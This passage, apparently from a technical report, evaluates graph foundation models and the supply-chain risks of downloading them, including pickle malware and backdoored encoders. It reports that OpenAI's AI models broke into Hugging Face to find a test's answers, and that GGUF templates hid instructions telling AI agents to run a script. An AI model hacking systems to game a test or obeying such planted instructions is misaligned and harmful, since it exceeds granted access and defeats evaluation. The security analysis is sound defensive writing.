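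SliGFM's node results also call for caution. With one label per class, it averaged 48.9% over nine graphs, compared with 47.4% for TFSGFM. Its three largest leads over the best competitor, from 2.6 to 3.9 points, were on Cora, Pubmed and Chameleon, all in its pre-training data. On the five graphs outside that data, it led by at most 1.5 points on four and trailed by 3 on the fifth.

### When fine-tuning made a protein model worse

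Mostafa and colleagues pre-trained their model, published in April 2026, on nine graphs of citations, co-authors, web pages and products, then applied it to protein networks. Proteins share no features with papers, so the model relies on graph structure. A program computes measures for each node, such as its number of links, its PageRank and the size of its community, and writes them as a line of text. A sentence encoder then embeds the text, although such encoders can have trouble with numbers. For a new graph, the researchers train a new input layer without labels for 2,000 to 5,000 steps.

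One test network, StringGO, has about 18,000 human proteins and three sets of labels: what a protein does chemically, where in the cell it works, and which biological processes it takes part in. The scores below are average ROC-AUC values in percent, where 50 is chance.

| Labels | Frozen encoder with a probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular function | 81.4 | 86.3 |
| Location in the cell | 81.1 | 87.4 |
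| Biological process | 80.5 | 68.7 |

Fine-tuning helped with the first two label sets but lowered the score for biological processes by almost 12 points, to slightly below the 69.3 of a GNN trained from scratch. Mostafa and colleagues attribute the drop to unstable training, caused by a label set that is larger, more varied and less balanced than the other two. That is plausible, but they ran all their experiments with a single random seed, so an unlucky run could account for part of the drop.

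They describe this as a case where supervised training failed to improve on zero-shot use. Their zero-shot method fits a probe to the same labels, so the result shows that training a few weights can work better than training all of them. The comparison does not test how the model performs without labels.

A smaller reversal occurred on Fold-PPI, where the researchers fine-tuned the encoder on 19 protein classes, then fitted a probe for five others with 20 labels each. Accuracy was 82.1%, compared with 83.4% for the encoder without fine-tuning. They suggest that fine-tuning had made the encoder too specific to the 19 classes. The difference is small, but it matters to a bank that expects new kinds of fraud, because an encoder fitted closely to last year's kinds may be slightly worse at distinguishing new ones.

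Fine-tuning clearly helped on the other two protein benchmarks, raising the score from 76.1 to 95.5 on one and from 71.0 to 77.5 on the other. A user can't tell in advance whether fine-tuning will help, but a probe takes little compute to fit, and its score on held-out labels is a baseline for judging fine-tuning. The fitted probe can also serve as the starting head for fine-tuning, so that training begins at roughly the probe's accuracy instead of with random head weights.

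## Testing whether a pre-trained model beats one trained from scratch

A lender could fit a probe or a graph prompt to a downloaded pre-trained model, or it could train an ordinary GNN from scratch on its own accounts. The pre-trained model is only worth using if it performs better than that GNN. It can perform worse because of negative transfer, in which what a model learned earlier hurts its performance on the new task.

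Papers often compare a pre-trained model with baselines that are easier to beat than a model trained from scratch. Sato tested Acacia's node classification against guessing and an untrained copy with random weights. Acacia beat both on three datasets but not on Pubmed, where only 60 of 19,717 papers have labels. Acacia reads at most 128 nodes around each paper, and often none of them had the right label. Beating an untrained copy shows that the model learned something from pre-training, but not whether the lender would have done better with its own GNN.

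### Setting up a fair test

1. Pick data like the data the model will meet in use. For the lender, that means its own payment graph with its real columns. If fraud changes from month to month, the test accounts should come from later months than the training accounts.
2. Divide the labelled accounts into training, validation and test sets, and give every model the same division.
3. Tune a classic GNN. Try several kinds, and let a search program vary the learning rate, the number of layers and the other settings.
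4. Add cheap baselines, such as a classifier that ignores the links, and decision trees that also receive the averages of each account's neighbours.
5. Look for leakage, which means that information about the test answers reaches the model too early. Duplicate nodes in the training and test sets cause it, and so does choosing settings by their test score.
6. Repeat every run with different random seeds. Record the hours of tuning, the seconds per prediction and the memory as well as the accuracy.

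Researchers skimp most often on tuning the baseline. Mostafa and colleagues, whose protein model appeared in the previous section, compared it with four GNNs that all had two layers, the same width and the same learning rate on every dataset. Some of the model's lead may come from this lack of tuning. A single baseline can be too weak even when it is tuned. Platonov and colleagues tried 100 settings for each of two implementations of GAT, a kind of GNN. On one task, predicting product prices, the two implementations scored 75.4 and 67.2.

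A paired comparison of repeated runs can detect a small but consistent lead that looks like noise in the averages. Suppose a GNN scores 66, 70 and 74 on three divisions of the data, and a pre-trained model scores 67, 71 and 75. The averages differ by only one point while each model's scores vary by several, but the pre-trained model wins by exactly one point each time. Running many comparisons creates the opposite risk, that chance differences will be mistaken for real wins. With nine models and ten datasets there are 90 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about four or five would look significant by chance. Graph benchmarks often report a single figure per model, so *GRAPHNETZ* (da Costa and Modenesi, 2026) offers software that applies paired tests and corrects for the number of comparisons.

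### Problems with the usual datasets

Researchers have mostly tested node prediction on citation networks, which are easy to obtain. Platonov and colleagues object that these all pose the same task, predicting a paper's subject, on similar graphs where linked papers tend to share a label. A model that had only learned to copy the label of neighbouring papers would therefore appear to transfer well. Many papers in these networks also appear to be mislabelled.

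The common alternatives also have faults. In Texas, a tiny graph of university web pages, one class has only a single node. Chameleon, a graph of Wikipedia pages, contains many duplicate nodes, so a copy of a test node can appear in the training data. Chameleon is also one of the three datasets on which SliGFM, from the previous section, had its largest leads. In the Actor dataset, the links don't seem to help with the task.

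Some people who build these models agree. In *Graph Learning Will Lose Relevance Due To Poor Benchmarks*, Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025) argue that poor datasets and fragmented evaluation have prevented truly useful graph foundation models. Finkelshtein also helped build TS-GNN, which came last or close to last on some of the tests below. TS-GNN's builders say in *Equivariance Everywhere All At Once* (2025), which introduced the model, that they designed it to predict numbers as well as classes. They used 28 datasets from the major graph libraries and found none with a number to predict.

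*GraphLand* (Bazhenov, Platonov and Prokhorenkova, 2025) is meant to fix this with 14 datasets from industrial applications. They differ in size, structure and features, and several involve predicting a number, such as a price or a view count. The data can also be split by time, so that a model trains on older data and is tested on newer data.

### The June 2026 re-evaluation

Platonov and colleagues ran nine graph foundation models on ten of the 14 GraphLand datasets. They left out the other four, which have a million nodes or more, because none of the nine models could process graphs that large. They used 10% of the nodes in each dataset for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing.

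For comparison, the researchers used four kinds of GNN, each in two implementations. All eight had standard improvements that many papers leave out of their baselines, such as normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range. Each of the eight got 100 trials on each dataset, for 8,000 trials in all. For the foundation models that allow further training, the researchers tried ten learning rates. Every score is an average over ten runs.

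The table shows four of the ten datasets. Scores are percentages and measure accuracy for hm-categories, average precision for the two-class dataset city-reviews, and the share of variation explained for the two numerical datasets. The GNN row gives the best score among the eight GNNs on each dataset.

| Model | hm-categories | city-reviews | city-roads-L | twitch-views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best tuned GNN | 73.5 | 78.5 | 55.3 | 78.0 |
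| OpenGraph | 9.9 | 58.5 | – | – |
| AnyGraph | 14.2 | 64.5 | – | – |
| TS-GNN | 20.1 | 36.9 | – | – |
| GCOPE | 19.6 | 66.1 | – | – |
| SAMGPT | 14.6 | 46.4 | – | – |
| MDGFM | 9.1 | 31.2 | – | – |
| TAG, in context | 58.7 | 78.9 | – | – |
| G2T-FM, fine-tuned | 65.6 | 80.7 | 62.2 | 74.9 |
| GraphPFN, in context | 55.3 | 80.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 |
| GraphPFN, fine-tuned | 78.7 | 80.9 | 64.1 | 79.0 |

The six models from OpenGraph to MDGFM, which are not PFNs, all lost by wide margins to every tuned GNN on every dataset where they were tested. On hm-categories, SAMGPT scored 14.6%, while a tuned GCN, one of the oldest and simplest GNNs, scored 70.0%. The researchers ran these six models only on classification, so this result covers just four datasets.

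Fine-tuned GraphPFN was best on all ten datasets. Its lead over the best GNN ranged from 1.0 point on twitch-views to 8.8 on city-roads-L. Without training on the new graph, it beat the best GNN on seven of the ten. On hm-categories, the only dataset with more than two classes, it trailed by 18 points before fine-tuning.

The comparison calls for caution because the same group ran it, built GraphPFN and G2T-FM, and created GraphLand. They may have made design choices with these datasets in mind. But they published the code for their GNN experiments, and the eight GNNs are stronger baselines than most papers use. TAG, which a different group built, gives some further support, as it beat the best GNN on three of the four classification datasets. Three of the four people who built TS-GNN also worked on TAG, so they have evidently taken up the PFN approach.

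The June study also compares only GNNs and foundation models, leaving out gradient-boosted trees, which are common in industry and which *GraphLand* compares with GNNs. A bank that already uses such trees to predict fraud would have to add them to the comparison. It should also split its data by time rather than at random, as the June study did, because a random split makes the test easier for every model.

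### Accuracy against time and memory

The makers of a pre-trained model have already done the pre-training, so users spend time only on tuning and prediction. The next table compares these times for GraphPFN and the stronger GAT, which had the best average rank of the eight GNNs. One model is faster to tune and the other is faster at prediction. Platonov and colleagues measured the times on high-end A100 graphics cards. Tuning time covers 100 trials for GAT and ten for GraphPFN, and prediction time covers one run over the dataset.

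| Dataset | GAT tuning | GraphPFN tuning | GAT prediction | GraphPFN prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tolokers-2 | 3.2 hours | 40 minutes | 0.05 seconds | 6 seconds |
| city-reviews | 20 hours | 26 hours | 0.24 seconds | 1.5 minutes |
| city-roads-L | 8 hours | 21 hours | 0.04 seconds | 59 seconds |
| hm-prices | 58 hours | 32 hours | 0.18 seconds | 2.5 minutes |

Neither GraphPFN nor the best GNN is consistently faster to tune. But nobody knows in advance which GNN will be best, and tuning all eight on tolokers-2 took about five and a half days. Tuning GraphPFN will often take less time than testing GNNs as thoroughly as this study did.

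GraphPFN took 120 to about 1,500 times as long as GAT to make predictions, partly because it averages ten passes. A single pass would cut the time to about a tenth, or 0.6 seconds on tolokers-2 and 15 seconds on hm-prices. Using one pass lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy by at most 1.3 points, and it still beat the best GNN on all eight datasets where the researchers tried this.

Memory may prevent the use of a pre-trained model before running time does. GraphPFN keeps a separate vector for every feature of every node, while a GNN keeps one vector per node. Fine-tuning GraphPFN on city-reviews took 147 gigabytes, too much for one 80-gigabyte GPU, while GAT needed 18 gigabytes.

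For a lender that scores its accounts overnight, the extra accuracy is probably worth a few minutes per run, but instant payment approvals still need a tuned GNN.

### With one label, or five

Three months earlier, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) had judged some of the same models more favourably in *Evaluating Progress in Graph Foundation Models*. The team includes people who built SAMGPT and GCOPE, so their benchmark is the closest thing to a defence of the losing models by their developers, although it came too early to be a reply.

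One benchmark tested eight models on 33 datasets, and separated the effect of a new graph's topic from the effect of its format. Topics include citations, shopping and molecules. Format includes whether the graph has several types of node, changes over time or carries text. For example, Cora and DBLP are both citation graphs, but Cora contains only papers, while DBLP also has authors, venues and terms as nodes. Earlier benchmarks varied the topic and mostly kept the format fixed.

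Yu and colleagues gave each model one or five labelled examples per class and repeated every test 250 times with different examples and seeds. Their baselines were GCN and GAT, trained from scratch on the same labels. The table compares SAMGPT with the better of the two baselines on graphs not used in its pre-training.

| Dataset | SAMGPT, 1 label | GNN, 1 label | SAMGPT, 5 labels | GNN, 5 labels |
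|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (banned users) | 56.5% | 48.0% | 58.1% | 48.1% |
| DGraph (loan fraud) | 39.4% | 33.5% | 40.6% | 41.2% |
| Pubmed (papers) | 49.2% | 48.6% | 62.2% | 65.7% |
| Products (shopping) | 22.7% | 22.1% | 31.2% | 43.7% |

With one label per class, SAMGPT beat the better GNN on eight of nine node datasets, though by more than two points on only three. With five labels per class, it won on five of the nine. The GNNs gained more from each extra label, which explains much of the difference between the two studies' results. In GraphLand, a tenth of all nodes have training labels, so a graph of 50,000 nodes has 5,000 labels, and a GNN can learn far more from those than from two.

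Graph foundation models may have a narrow niche where labels are extremely scarce, but the evidence is noisy. On T-Finance, a graph of accounts where the task is to find fraud, GCN's accuracy with five labels was 48%, give or take 40 points depending on the set of examples. With swings that large, it was probably labeling nearly every account fraudulent in some runs and nearly every account honest in others. A lender with five confirmed frauds would need to check alarms by hand before relying on them, whether the model was pre-trained or trained from scratch.

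The models are also slow to adapt. With five labels per class on Elliptic, the older Bitcoin graph, SAMGPT took about 150 times as long as GCN and reached 53.1% accuracy, compared with 51.9% for GCN.

### New topics and new formats

To isolate the effect of topic, Yu and colleagues pre-trained each model once on citation graphs alone and once on a mixture of topics. The mixture was better at least half the time in five of seven topics. Molecules were an exception, even though only the mixture contained molecules. On PCBA, a large set of molecules, the model MDGPT scored 62.5% after training on citations and 55.5% after training on the mixture. Both figures vary by more than 20 points between runs, so the gap may not be real, but several other models showed the same pattern. Yu and colleagues conclude that a shared topic is a poor predictor of whether transfer will work.

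*Reification as a Transferable Vocabulary* (2026) reports a similarly surprising result for knowledge graphs. Its model was trained on a graph from Freebase, a public collection of facts, and was weak on graphs from Wikidata, another such collection. Retraining it on a Wikidata graph slightly lowered its score on the Wikidata graphs, by 0.003, and lowered its average over 40 graphs by 0.059.

The test of format compared pre-training on plain graphs only with pre-training on many formats. Using many formats usually helped on graphs that carry text, graphs with several relations, and graphs where linked nodes differ. It tended to hurt on graphs that change over time and on those with several types of node. On ogbn-mag, a graph of papers, authors and institutions with 349 classes, SAMGPT scored 7.4% after pre-training on plain graphs and 5.3% after pre-training on many formats. Using many formats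 may therefore hurt on banks' graphs, which usually have several types of node and change every day.

### Language models against word counts

One for All and CHARM use a language model to read the text on each node, and many newer methods do something similar. In *Big Claims, Small Margins*, Podstawski (October 2026) tested how much accuracy these methods add over four baselines that need almost no compute. He took three recent papers, recovered the exact data split each one used, and ran the baselines on the same test nodes, for a total of 24 tasks. He gave each baseline 50 trials and chose its settings using only validation scores.

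Three of the baselines start from word counts, with rare words weighted more heavily. The most successful one, Correct & Smooth, uses no neural network and takes the links into account in two steps. Suppose a word-count classifier gives P, a known fraudster, a 0.6 probability of fraud. That is 0.4 too low, so the method passes part of the error along the links and raises Q's probability too. It then averages each node's corrected prediction with those of its neighbours.

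The table compares each baseline with the best language-model result that the original paper reported for the task.

| Baseline | Uses links | Median gap (points) | Within 3 points or better | Language model significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | No | 5.5 | 3 of 24 | 17 of 22 |
| Word counts, own and neighbours' | Yes | 3.0 | 12 of 24 | 16 of 22 |
| Correct & Smooth on word counts | Yes | 2.3 | 15 of 24 | 12 of 22 |
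| Sentence embeddings and a small network | No | 2.8 | 12 of 24 | 10 of 22 |

The language models generally score higher, and on the Reddit dataset they lead Correct & Smooth by more than ten points. Elsewhere their lead is often only a few points. On a graph of Amazon products, three of the four baselines beat the best language-model method, including one that uses only word counts and ignores the graph's links. The gap also tends to shrink with more labels. On Citeseer, another citation graph, Correct & Smooth trailed by 2.4 points with few labels and by 0.2 with many.

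The baselines face a hard comparison because each is measured against the best of several methods. But Podstawski did not rerun the language-model methods, so the study relies on their published scores and does not show what they would score under the same rules.

Podstawski also gives reasons to doubt some of the published numbers. In the released code, he found several projects that chose settings or checkpoints by their test score. In a reconstruction of one case, this raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average and at most 0.91, which is enough to create a narrow win but not a large one. Other faults could matter more. One program paired the texts of Cora's papers with the labels of different papers. A word-count classifier scored 29% with that error and 81% without it. The paper behind the program had concluded that text was of little use on Cora. In another case, two papers' results for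 the same method on the same split of Pubmed differed by 12.5 points, probably because their set-ups differed.

Baseline scores can also mislead. In the paper that introduced UniGraph, a graph foundation model for text, an ordinary GCN scored 48% on Cora. The original GCN paper reported 81.5% with the same number of labels. The two papers used different features, so the gap doesn't prove a mistake, but the 48% alone would give readers a poor idea of what a GCN can do.

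### How to recognise negative transfer

A low score alone does not prove that pre-training did harm. SAMGPT's 14.6% on hm-categories could come from its training graphs or from its design, which in Yu and colleagues' set-up reduces every graph's features to 50 numbers. Researchers can test this by running the same model twice on the new graph, once from its pre-trained weights and once from random ones, with the same tuning for both. If the model scores higher when it starts from random weights, pre-training lowered its score. Neither large study ran this comparison for SAMGPT.

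Song and colleagues made this comparison for the objectives they tested, and they single out VGAE as a case of severe negative transfer. They take this as a sign that the pre-training architecture has to match the one used for the later task.

A pre-trained model is better than one trained from scratch only if it scores higher at the end of training. In *A Scalable Pretraining Framework for Link Prediction with Efficient Adaptation* (2025), a pre-trained GCN starts with a lower loss and better validation scores than one trained from scratch. That head start saves time, but it doesn't show that the final model is better. Fine-tuning can also erase what a model learned in pre-training, so that the user does the extra work of pre-training for roughly the same result as training from scratch. Song and colleagues found that GAT gained less from pre-training than GCN did, and that its weights moved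 further from their starting values.

Negative transfer can occur even when the graph stays the same. *Same Graph Cross-Task Transfer in GNNs* (2026) tested transfer between node classification and link prediction on one graph. Training on node classification first tended to help link prediction, at least where linked nodes share labels. The opposite order helped less and sometimes did harm, which matters because link prediction is a common pre-training task. Training on both tasks together was safer.

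Another sign is that adding more training graphs makes a model worse. On Cora with five labels per class, SAMGPT scored 62.2%, although Cora was among its many pre-training graphs. A GCN trained from scratch scored 69.9%. GraphPrompt, an older method from some of the same researchers, scored 72.8% after pre-training on Cora alone. SAMGPT and GraphPrompt differ in other ways too, but Yu and colleagues themselves suggest that training on many domains may be the problem, because one domain can dominate or the model may be unable to use the others for the new task.

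### Why Meta's model won

GraphBFF, Meta's model, beat every baseline on ten internal tasks, while SAMGPT, GCOPE and the rest lost on public data. The simplest explanation is that Meta never had to reconcile different features. Its pre-training and test graphs have the same node types with the same columns, so the weights learned for those columns still apply. SAMGPT has to adapt to columns that were not in its pre-training data, using only a handful of labels.

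That can't be the whole explanation. Song and colleagues removed the mismatch by giving all their graphs features from one sentence encoder, but pre-training on a citation graph still helped little on shopping graphs. The results on molecules and Wikidata suggest that a common subject isn't enough either. Meta's graphs may share more than columns or subject. The same company records them in the same way, often about the same kinds of people and businesses, so a pattern of links that predicts one thing may well predict another.

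*Diagnosing Graph Neural Networks*, a 2026 conference paper, suggests a more basic reason why GNNs often score well on the dataset they were trained on and poorly on others: training may barely change their internal representations. Such a network would fit its answers to one dataset without learning much that is useful on another. If this is right, adding more graphs to the pre-training mixture won't help by itself.

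GraphPFN shows that a model can do well on graphs unlike any it trained on, because its ability to interpret a new dataset depends much less on what the columns mean. Most of its weights come from LimiX, a model for ordinary tables. When both models worked in context, G2T-FM, which uses LimiX without any pre-training on graphs, had an average rank of 5.2, close to GraphPFN's 4.7. Much of GraphPFN's advantage over tuned GNNs may therefore come from its ability to handle tables. Pre-training on graphs seems to help mainly after fine-tuning, when GraphPFN did much better than G2T-FM.

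The June study covers only node properties, so it gives no reason to reject ULTRA for filling in missing facts or a molecule model for predicting toxicity. It also doesn't refute Meta's result, because it includes no model trained on one company's graphs and then tested on others from the same company. Meta's result may be partly due to its small baselines. Meta could measure how much of its lead remains by running eight GNNs, with 100 trials each, on the same ten tasks.

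## What a downstream user inherits, and where it can be tampered with

*GraphPFN* adds graph layers to LimiX, a tabular model trained by another group. A lender that adopts GraphPFN therefore relies on two outside groups and on the websites that store their files. These suppliers are upstream of the lender, which is downstream because it builds on their work.

### What comes from outside

A project may import up to six things. The last row of the table covers the hub, a site such as Hugging Face where people share models.

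| Part | Who controls it | What tampering could achieve | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training graphs | Whoever collected the data, and anyone who could add nodes to it | A backdoor in every model trained on them | Very little, if the model arrives already trained |
| Text encoder or tabular model used as a component | Another research group or company | Wrong predictions in every graph model that contains it | Its name, if the documentation gives it |
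| Encoder weights | The team that pre-trained the model | Errors of the attacker's choice when a trigger is present | Numbers that nobody can interpret, and accuracy on ordinary accounts |
| Prompts | Usually the user, sometimes a supplier | The same errors, in the task the prompt serves | A short list of numbers |
| Loading code | The model's developers, and the makers of the libraries they use | Theft of data, or control of the computer | Everything, if someone reads the code |
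| Hub account | Its owner, the hub, and anyone who steals the login | Replacement of any file the account serves | The account's name and its history of changes |

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trojaning the Alignment*, study an attacker who tampers with a public graph and a text encoder. Such graphs usually accept outside contributions and text encoders come ready-made, so a contributor or provider can alter both before the victim downloads them. The victim then trains the graph model privately and assigns the labels, so the attacker never sees the finished model and can't relabel any nodes. By contrast, Luo and colleagues assume an attacker who controls all of pre-training and publishes the finished encoder, but knows nothing about the graphs and tasks people will use it for.

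Both situations occur in practice. A lender that trains its own encoder on public graphs avoids the hostile supplier that Luo and colleagues describe, but it still has to trust the graphs and any text encoder it uses.

Few models have all six parts. ULTRA, for example, has no text encoder. GraphPFN learned about graphs from synthetic ones, so nobody could have tampered with it by adding fake papers to a citation network. Its users still rely on the program that generated the graphs. Most users train their own prompts, but a supplier could provide one, and it would be hard to inspect. The second bank's prompt in the section on adaptation, (−1.2, 2), gave correct answers without describing how the two banks differed, and a malicious prompt would look much the same.

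The tabular components deserve more attention than they get. Platonov and colleagues also ran G2T-FM and TAG on unmodified copies of LimiX. One tampered LimiX file could therefore affect all three models that did well in their comparison, although GraphPFN's extra training might weaken a backdoor. A lender that checked GraphPFN's predictions against G2T-FM's might miss the tampering, because both models can inherit it from LimiX.

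A user may import such a component without noticing. TabPFN's developer, Prior Labs, distributes it as a Python package that downloads the weights the first time someone fits a model, so approving the package also means approving that download.

### How published graph models reach their users

Hugging Face hosts the version of ULTRA trained on 50 knowledge graphs as *ultra_50g*. Its weights are in a 684-kilobyte file in the safetensors format, which stores numbers and a description of how to arrange them. ULTRA's weights, about 169,000 at four bytes each, take up 676 kilobytes, so the file has little room for anything else.

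The weights are useless without code, which the same repository also supplies. To load the model, ULTRA's instructions on Hugging Face have the user either copy the repository and run its Python files or set `trust_remote_code`, an option that lets a library fetch and run them. Either way, the user runs someone else's code, and the safe format of the weights doesn't protect against malicious code. A personal account with a single contributor publishes the weights and the code.

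| Model | Source of the weights | File type | Source of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ULTRA | Hugging Face (personal account), and GitHub for two versions | safetensors on Hugging Face, .pth on GitHub | The same two sites |
| GraphAny | GitHub | .pt | The same GitHub repository |
| LimiX-16M, used by GraphPFN, G2T-FM and TAG | Hugging Face (organisation account) | .ckpt | GitHub |

Files that end in .pt, .pth or .ckpt usually rely on pickle, Python's standard way of saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can run other code. The heise online news report *Hugging Face* describes two malicious models that used this feature and that Hugging Face's scanners did not flag as unsafe.

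Hugging Face shows users some of what a pickle file will do. On the page for *TabICL*, another tabular model, the site marks the weights as a pickle and lists the three Python components that the file imports. The page belongs to Dataiku, a software company that copied the model from its developer's account. Nothing suggests that the copy differs from the original, but a user who downloads it has to trust Dataiku as well as the developer.

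The installation guide for *LimiX* sends users to Hugging Face for the weights and to GitHub for the code, and Hugging Face's *LimiX-2M* page does the same for a smaller version. An attacker who broke into either site could tamper with what users download, so a cautious user would have to check both.

A digital signature would help to show that a file came from a particular developer and that nobody had changed it since. ULTRA's file list contains no signature. The instructions for GraphAny (by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues) and for *GraphPFN* mention neither a signature nor a hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if the file does. Users of these models mostly have to trust the accounts and sites the files come from. Even a valid signature wouldn't protect them from a hostile developer, who could sign a backdoored model.

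### Real attacks through model files

On 26 November 2026, a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face found five malicious models. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counts 2,428 downloads of them. Fewer people may have been affected, because one person can download a model several times. Two models contained a Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. The other three contained hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script.

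Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). But an identical copy of one file was still available on Ollama, another service that distributes language models, and its page showed 173 downloads. Removing a model from a hub also does not delete the copies people have already downloaded.

All five were language models in GGUF, a format for running them on one's own computer, and the attacks would not transfer easily to graph models. Düzgün points out that an attacker can't append a program to a safetensors file like ULTRA's, because the loader rejects files with unexplained extra data. The hidden instructions were in the template that a language model's software applies to each conversation, and ULTRA and GraphPFN don't process conversations. A graph model that includes a language model, as CHARM does, could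 be exposed.

Five in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but that is not the site's overall malware rate, because the count covers only malicious GGUF files and attackers also use other formats. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that the security company Protect AI had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of them. That figure probably overstates the number of attacks, since a suspicious file isn't necessarily malicious.

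An attack from the same week relied on a loading method closer to the one people use for graph models. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes fake language models built to steal passwords and keys from anyone who loaded them with `trust_remote_code` switched on. ULTRA's instructions use the same option. One of the fakes had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The site disabled all 13 repositories on the day the attack began, and the security company JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

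Leaving the option off has not always been enough. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports flaws in a library for image models that let a repository run code without the user's permission. Hugging Face fixed them on 1 May 2026. The security company that found the flaws also reported a similar one in transformers, the library that ULTRA's instructions use. One of the flaws would have let an attacker briefly change a popular repository and then restore it, so a user who inspected the repository afterwards would have seen nothing wrong.

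Popularity is also a poor guide to whether a model can be trusted. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a malicious repository that imitated an OpenAI model and used nearly the same description. It had over 200,000 downloads and was among the site's top trending repositories before Hugging Face removed it. A lender could download a malicious imitation of a graph model if it searched for the model's name and chose the result with the most downloads.

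In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI models broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intrusion came through a malicious dataset and reached some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models and verified that its published software was clean. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for the answers to a test they had been given.

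Although this break-in did not involve graph models either, it matters to their users because an intruder with enough access to a hub could replace many developers' files at once. Control of the hub may also change through a sale. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, announced in September that Nvidia had agreed to buy the company for about $12.9 billion and promised to keep it open to models from every developer.

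No public report describes a real attack through a graph foundation model. This suggests that malicious files are uncommon, because security companies regularly scan the model hubs and would probably have found some otherwise. It is much weaker evidence that backdoored weights are uncommon, because those scans can't detect them. Graph foundation models also have few users so far, which has given criminals little reason to attack them.

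### Clean files with harmful weights

Malware in a model file and a backdoor in the weights reach the user in the same download but have little else in common.

| | Malicious file | Backdoored weights |
|---|---|---|
| When it does harm | When someone opens the file or runs its code | When an input contains the trigger |
| What the attacker gains | Data, passwords or control of the computer | Wrong predictions of the attacker's choice |
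| Can a malware scan find it? | Often | No |
| Does it survive a move to safetensors? | Code in a pickle does not | Yes |
| Known cases with graph models | None | Laboratory experiments only |

Hugging Face labels ULTRA's weights file "Safe". The label is about whether the file is safe to open, and is no evidence about how the model treats a fraudulent account. A scanner would not distinguish a backdoored version from the original, because both files would be lists of 169,000 numbers.

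An accuracy test on ordinary inputs won't reveal the backdoor either. Lin and colleagues add that because people reuse graph models and their components, one compromised part can end up in many applications.

An encoder can be attacked even if its file exactly matches the developer's original. Luo and colleagues' attack, covered in the next section, leaves a clean encoder's weights unchanged and searches for triggers to which it already responds.

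### Influencing an account through its neighbours

A fraudster can sometimes mislead a graph model about a record by changing only the record's neighbours, whereas misleading a model that processes one record at a time requires changing the record itself.

Take account P again, with 8 payments a day and an age of one year. Its only neighbour is Q, and the example encoder and node head from earlier sections give P a 0.92 probability of fraud. The fraudster now buys an old account, S, which makes one payment a day and has existed for ten years, and uses it to send P a small sum. P's own features are still (8, 1), but its average with its neighbours changes:

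$$\tfrac{1}{3}\big[(8,1)+(2,3)+(1,10)\big]\approx(3.7,\,4.7)$$

The encoder turns this into (0, 4.7), and the head returns a probability of 0.01. One payment has made P look honest.

The same payment would also affect a tabular model. In the table that G2T-FM or TAG uses, P's own age and payments per day stay the same, but the mean age of its neighbours rises from 3 to 6.5. Labelled accounts are part of the input to these models too, so an attacker who changed the neighbours of a few labelled accounts might shift the predictions for accounts that have no link to them.

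This example needs only an encoder that takes neighbours into account, not a backdoor. But the fraudster had to know that the model treats old accounts as a sign of honesty. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the pattern before publishing the encoder, so the attack depends less on what the lender's model has learned.

How easily an attacker can add neighbours depends heavily on the graph. Luo and colleagues give the example of a system that ranks papers by citations, where someone could publish dummy papers that cite the target. Fake user accounts could have a similar effect on recommendations in online shopping, but an outsider can hardly add a junction to a city's road network. The idea doesn't apply to molecules, because attaching atoms produces a different molecule. Luo and colleagues name drug discovery among the applications at risk, but their attack is on node classification, so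 it doesn't show how a trigger would work there.

The attacker also has limited control over the new nodes' features. A fraudster can choose how many payments an account makes but can't make a new account ten years old. If S were brand-new, P's probability of fraud would fall only from 0.92 to 0.90. Luo and colleagues let a small network choose the features of the trigger nodes, and its training objective doesn't prevent it from choosing values that a real account could not have. The success rates in such experiments may therefore be higher than an attacker would achieve against a bank that calculates most features from its own records.

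### One encoder, many sets of labels

Researchers had studied backdoors in ordinary GNNs for years before graph foundation models appeared. Luo and colleagues identify three assumptions behind that work: the attacker knows the labels of the final task, the training graph comes from the same domain as the graph in use, and the user leaves the model unchanged. Under these assumptions, an attacker could train a fraud detector for a bank on accounts like the bank's own, train it to label an account "honest" whenever three particular accounts were attached to it, and expect the bank to use the model unchanged.

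All three assumptions can fail for a shared encoder. The missing labels are the hardest problem for the attacker, because each user trains a separate head. Suppose the attacker supplies an encoder that maps every triggered account to (0, 4), the embedding of the honest account R. The lender's fraud head has weights of 1.5 and −1, so it gives such an account a 0.02 probability of fraud, as the attacker wants. A second lender uses the same encoder to predict which customers will repay a loan, with head weights of 1 and −0.5. This head gives the same account a 0.12 probability of repaying, so the lender refuses the loan.

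Earlier attacks on pre-trained graph encoders did not solve this. According to Luo and colleagues, one of them, GCBA, requires the attacker to know the user's classes. Another, CrossBA, doesn't, but it sends every triggered node to a single class that the attacker can't choose. Luo and colleagues instead prepare several target embeddings, each with its own triggers. Once the encoder is in use, the attacker tries triggers for a few of these targets and watches the results, for example on a public ranking of papers. A fraudster would have a cruder signal, such as whether the bank freezes an account, and every failed attempt could lose the fraudster an account and alert investigators.

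The change of domain makes triggers easier to spot. Three attached accounts that each make 100 payments a day might go unnoticed in a graph of wholesalers but would stand out among pensioners. A supplier who doesn't know where the encoder will be used can't choose a fixed trigger that looks ordinary everywhere, so Luo and colleagues generate a new trigger for each target.

The third assumption still holds for many users. Fine-tuning may weaken or erase a backdoor by changing the weights it depends on, but a lender with few labels would probably choose a method that leaves those weights unchanged.

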